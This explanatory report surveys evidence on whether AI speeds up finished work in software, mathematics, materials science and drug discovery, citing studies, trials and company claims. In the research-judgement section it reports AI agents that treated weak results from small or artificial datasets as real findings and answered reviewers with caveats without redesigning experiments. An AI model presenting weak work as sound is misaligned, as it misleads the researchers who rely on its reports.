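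Sumner spent three hours working out the translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once, and at least two copies reviewed each piece of code that another had written. Writing the Rust code took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Most of the other eight days went on getting the program to run and pass its tests.

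Few projects are as easy to check as Bun, which already had more than a million automated checks that worked whatever language it was written in. Its developers had also settled nearly all the design questions when they wrote the old program. Even so, the tests missed 19 known faults, which the team fixed later.

Sumner added the new code to Bun's main version on 14 May, but he wasn't yet confident enough to release it. Anthropic's coding tool began using it on 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison confirmed this from his own copy of the tool, but also noted that Bun's latest full release on 19 July was still the old version (Willison, 2026).

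Finishing the port in 11 days instead of a year is about 33 times faster. Including the checking up to 19 July, the work took 77 days. If a port by human engineers had needed the same period of checking, it would have taken 431 days, so the overall speedup would be less than six times.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians don't usually have ready-made tests, but a computer can check any proof they write in Lean. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

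OpenAI said that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model to repeat the results.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 problems has one main result, about 156 have been proved in Lean. The Lean files are public, so outsiders can check the proofs.

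Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the code. Someone still has to make sure that this statement is the one mathematicians care about, and that the accompanying paper explains the same proof.

OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Four weeks after the release, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the formal proof in Lean doesn't match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. Mathematicians therefore probably have a correct proof, but the paper doesn't explain it.

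More than half of the October results had no Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and revised another 14. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

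Checking the manuscripts takes far longer than writing them. If the model spent three hours on each of the 722 manuscripts, it spent about 2,200 hours in total. If an expert needed a 40-hour week to check each one, checking them all would take one person about 14 years. Poor writing adds to the work. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Narayanan and Kapoor warned about this kind of backlog, though Lean can check some of the manuscripts.

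Outsiders have checked some earlier AI results more thoroughly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model answered a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians studied the proof and wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Some machine-checked proofs by the start-up Axiom have also appeared in peer-reviewed journals. In a few cases Axiom's system completely proved an open problem in about 24 hours, according to the company's founding mathematician, quoted in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

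OpenAI said in late October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which particle physicists rely on, is mathematically sound. The company hasn't published the 1,147-page proof, so outsiders can't yet count it as a result.

Some AI proofs work by combining existing ideas. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result from OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Similarly, years passed before battery researchers combined Goodenough's electrode with carbon. AI can apparently shorten such delays a great deal, at least where a proof is enough to test the combination.

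### From more code to more software

There is more independent data on software than on mathematics. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic code completion to agents that work alone.

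| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Part of the drop occurs because AI can write long code where a person would write short code, so 17 times as many lines doesn't mean 17 times as much work. But commits also rose much more than releases, by 180% compared with 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to weak links, the tasks that AI had sped up much less. People still have to review changes, fit them together and decide when a product is ready.

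They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. A simplified version of their model shows what that means. Suppose code and human review matter equally at first, and set the starting amount of each to 1. Then

software output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × review^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (σ − 1)/σ, where σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and review, is 0.25. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its starting level and review stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26%. If the extra output then had to pass through a second human stage of the same kind, the 24% gain would shrink to about 9%.

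The estimate of 0.25 is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy, so it supports their view of weak links. But it applies while people still do the later stages, and we can't tell from it how soon AI could take them over.

The 30% figure may also understate the gain, because developers might put more features into each release. To see whether people were using more software, Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of the four. More of the new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. These apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data leave out software that companies buy or write for their own use, which could have improved more.

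### One company that doubled its output

Inside companies, AI has started to take over code review as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

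The company's output nearly doubled in the tenth month. The announcement itself made little difference. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they first used AI, and their output kept rising as they gained experience. After accounting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that typical use multiplied output by about 1.5. Output doubled after around nine months of use.

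Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than earlier ones. Most of the gain was in newer projects, with hardly any in old code.

Pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated tools soon reviewed more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company didn't have to undo or repair a larger share of its changes, so it seems quality hasn't fallen so far. But some faults, such as a design that makes later changes difficult, could take years to appear.

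The company was keen on AI tools and paid for unlimited use of them, so it probably gained more than the average company would. Its developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Merged changes are closer to a finished product than lines of code are, but the study doesn't show whether customers got new features twice as fast.

Earlier studies found anything from a 56% speed-up on small, isolated tasks to a slowdown. In a randomised trial in 2025, experienced developers working on open-source software took 19% longer with AI. That result shouldn't be applied to the tools of late 2026, but it is a good reason to measure speed instead of asking developers whether they feel faster.

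### Research judgement

Good code isn't enough to make a good research paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and computing power for experiments, but couldn't find the answers online. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' work.

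The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents often started with sensible ideas, some similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

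A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. That makes it less likely that the first model or its software caused the problems.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped run the study, are sceptical that AI will speed up science. But the scores were so low that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could do much better.

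Anthropic's figures for its own research look more favourable. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages. The company has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

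The two findings are compatible. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). Doubling the pace that way would require AI to do at least half the work, measured by the time it used to take. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, if people spend much of their time checking what Claude did.

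### Autonomous laboratories and new materials

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. The best work of 2025 and 2026 has sped up this cycle for particular tasks.

In 2025, Delgado-Licona and colleagues at North Carolina State University described in *Nature Chemical Engineering* a system that makes quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays, by pumping chemicals through a narrow tube. Earlier systems waited for each reaction to settle before measuring it. The new one keeps changing the mixture and measures it as it flows, as often as every half second, so it collects at least ten times as much data in the same time. The engineers avoided part of a wait that had looked unavoidable. But the tenfold gain is in data, and someone still has to turn a good recipe into a product that a factory can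 make.

In a project announced in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to lower the cost of making a protein in a mixture of cell parts, without growing living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds. The companies say their method cost 40% less than the previous best one.

The experiment covered only one protein, and people still prepared the chemicals. No human team pursued the same goal with the same robots, so we can't tell how much GPT-5's choices helped and how much came from being able to run 36,000 reactions. The rounds also had to run one after another, because each design used the previous round's results.

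The slow stage in developing AI-proposed materials is making and testing them. Microsoft's MatterGen, which Zeni and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, generates crystal structures with requested properties. The team made one of the suggested materials in a laboratory. They had asked for a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals and measured 169, which is quite close for a first attempt, but the result covers only one material. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt has since argued that the compound isn't new, because it matches one reported in 1972.

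There is no reliable figure for how much AI has increased the number of useful new materials. The most impressive claim came from a widely reported 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, who wrote that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with AI and brought more new products to market. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the results.

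Credit for one discovery in biology is disputed. According to Reuters, Anthropic said on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told the *New York Times* that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

The dispute affects the measured speed-up as well as who gets credit. If the group's findings led Claude to the enzymes, those four years count towards the total time. If Claude found the enzymes independently, most of the four years might have been avoidable. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing records of what Claude had access to and when.

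### Drugs in human trials

AlphaFold has been available long enough to show how an early gain in research affects medicine. AlphaFold 2 won a protein-prediction contest in 2020, and biologists now use its structures routinely. Google DeepMind cites an Innovation Growth Lab analysis that found researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. More productive researchers may have adopted it sooner, so AlphaFold might not have caused the whole difference.

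There is no similar evidence that AlphaFold has shortened the time to an approved drug. Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs has worked on designing drugs with AlphaFold and its successors since 2021. In January 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected its first human trials by the end of that year, later than he had originally planned. Knowing a protein's shape can help chemists design a molecule that binds to it, but they still have to find out whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

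The best-documented AI-designed drug is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose both the protein to target and the molecule. In 2025 Xu and colleagues published a trial in *Nature Medicine* that randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. At the end, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

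That is encouraging, but the groups were small and the margins of error for the two figures overlapped. The trial mainly tested safety, and twelve weeks is short for a disease that worsens over years, so the drug still needed larger and longer trials.

Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate, and about 30 months to reach the first human trial. In the earlier example of a typical drug that takes 16 years, the work before human trials took five and a half years. Cutting that to two and a half would shorten the whole process to 13 years, making it only about 1.2 times as fast. The usual saving from AI may be smaller, because Insilico publicises its quickest projects.

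Other drugs have had mixed results. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two phase III trials, which took about two years. Chemists designed it with software that combines physical simulation and machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Also in 2025, the company Recursion dropped an AI-discovered drug for a brain blood-vessel disorder because longer follow-up didn't confirm the early signs of benefit.

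AI could matter more by reducing drug failures. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of the 24 drugs that had completed phase I succeeded, as did four of the ten that had completed phase II. The phase I rate is much better than the usual 52%. AI may have selected safer molecules, or companies may have used it on familiar targets.

Phase II is a better test of whether a drug works, but the evidence from it is very weak. If AI made no difference and each drug had the usual 29% chance of success, four or more of the ten would still succeed about a third of the time.

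### Is any field producing finished results faster?

Mathematics is the best candidate for a field that AI has already sped up. If roughly 150 of OpenAI's results have sound Lean proofs of the right statements, the model has answered open questions far faster than a research group usually does. But many of those questions may be minor, and few mathematicians have had time to study the answers. It is also unclear how many other mathematicians can build on proofs that even specialists find hard to read.

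The gains in software have been modest. Developers who adopted AI put out about 30% more releases, and one company that adopted it enthusiastically roughly doubled the number of code changes it merged, but use of new apps hasn't risen. In materials and medicine, AI has sped up the early stages of some projects, but there is not yet good evidence in either field of more finished products or shorter times from start to finish.

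Four measurements would show whether this is changing:

- **Mathematics.** Researchers could take a list of open problems fixed before 2025 and count how many get a proof each year that Lean has checked and outside experts have matched to the original question. AI companies would have to publish their failed attempts too.
- **Software.** Companies could record the time from a customer's request to regular use of the feature, along with the faults that appear over the following year.
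- **Materials.** The useful count is of new materials that a second laboratory has made and that a company sells in a product. The number of structures a model has proposed doesn't matter.
- **Drugs.** Regulators could compare the time from choosing a target to approval for drugs found with and without AI. They would need a register of every AI project at the start, so that companies couldn't leave out the ones they abandoned.

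The software data could be available within a year or two. The first large group of drugs designed with the AI systems of 2026 probably won't finish trials until the mid-2030s, unless trials get shorter.
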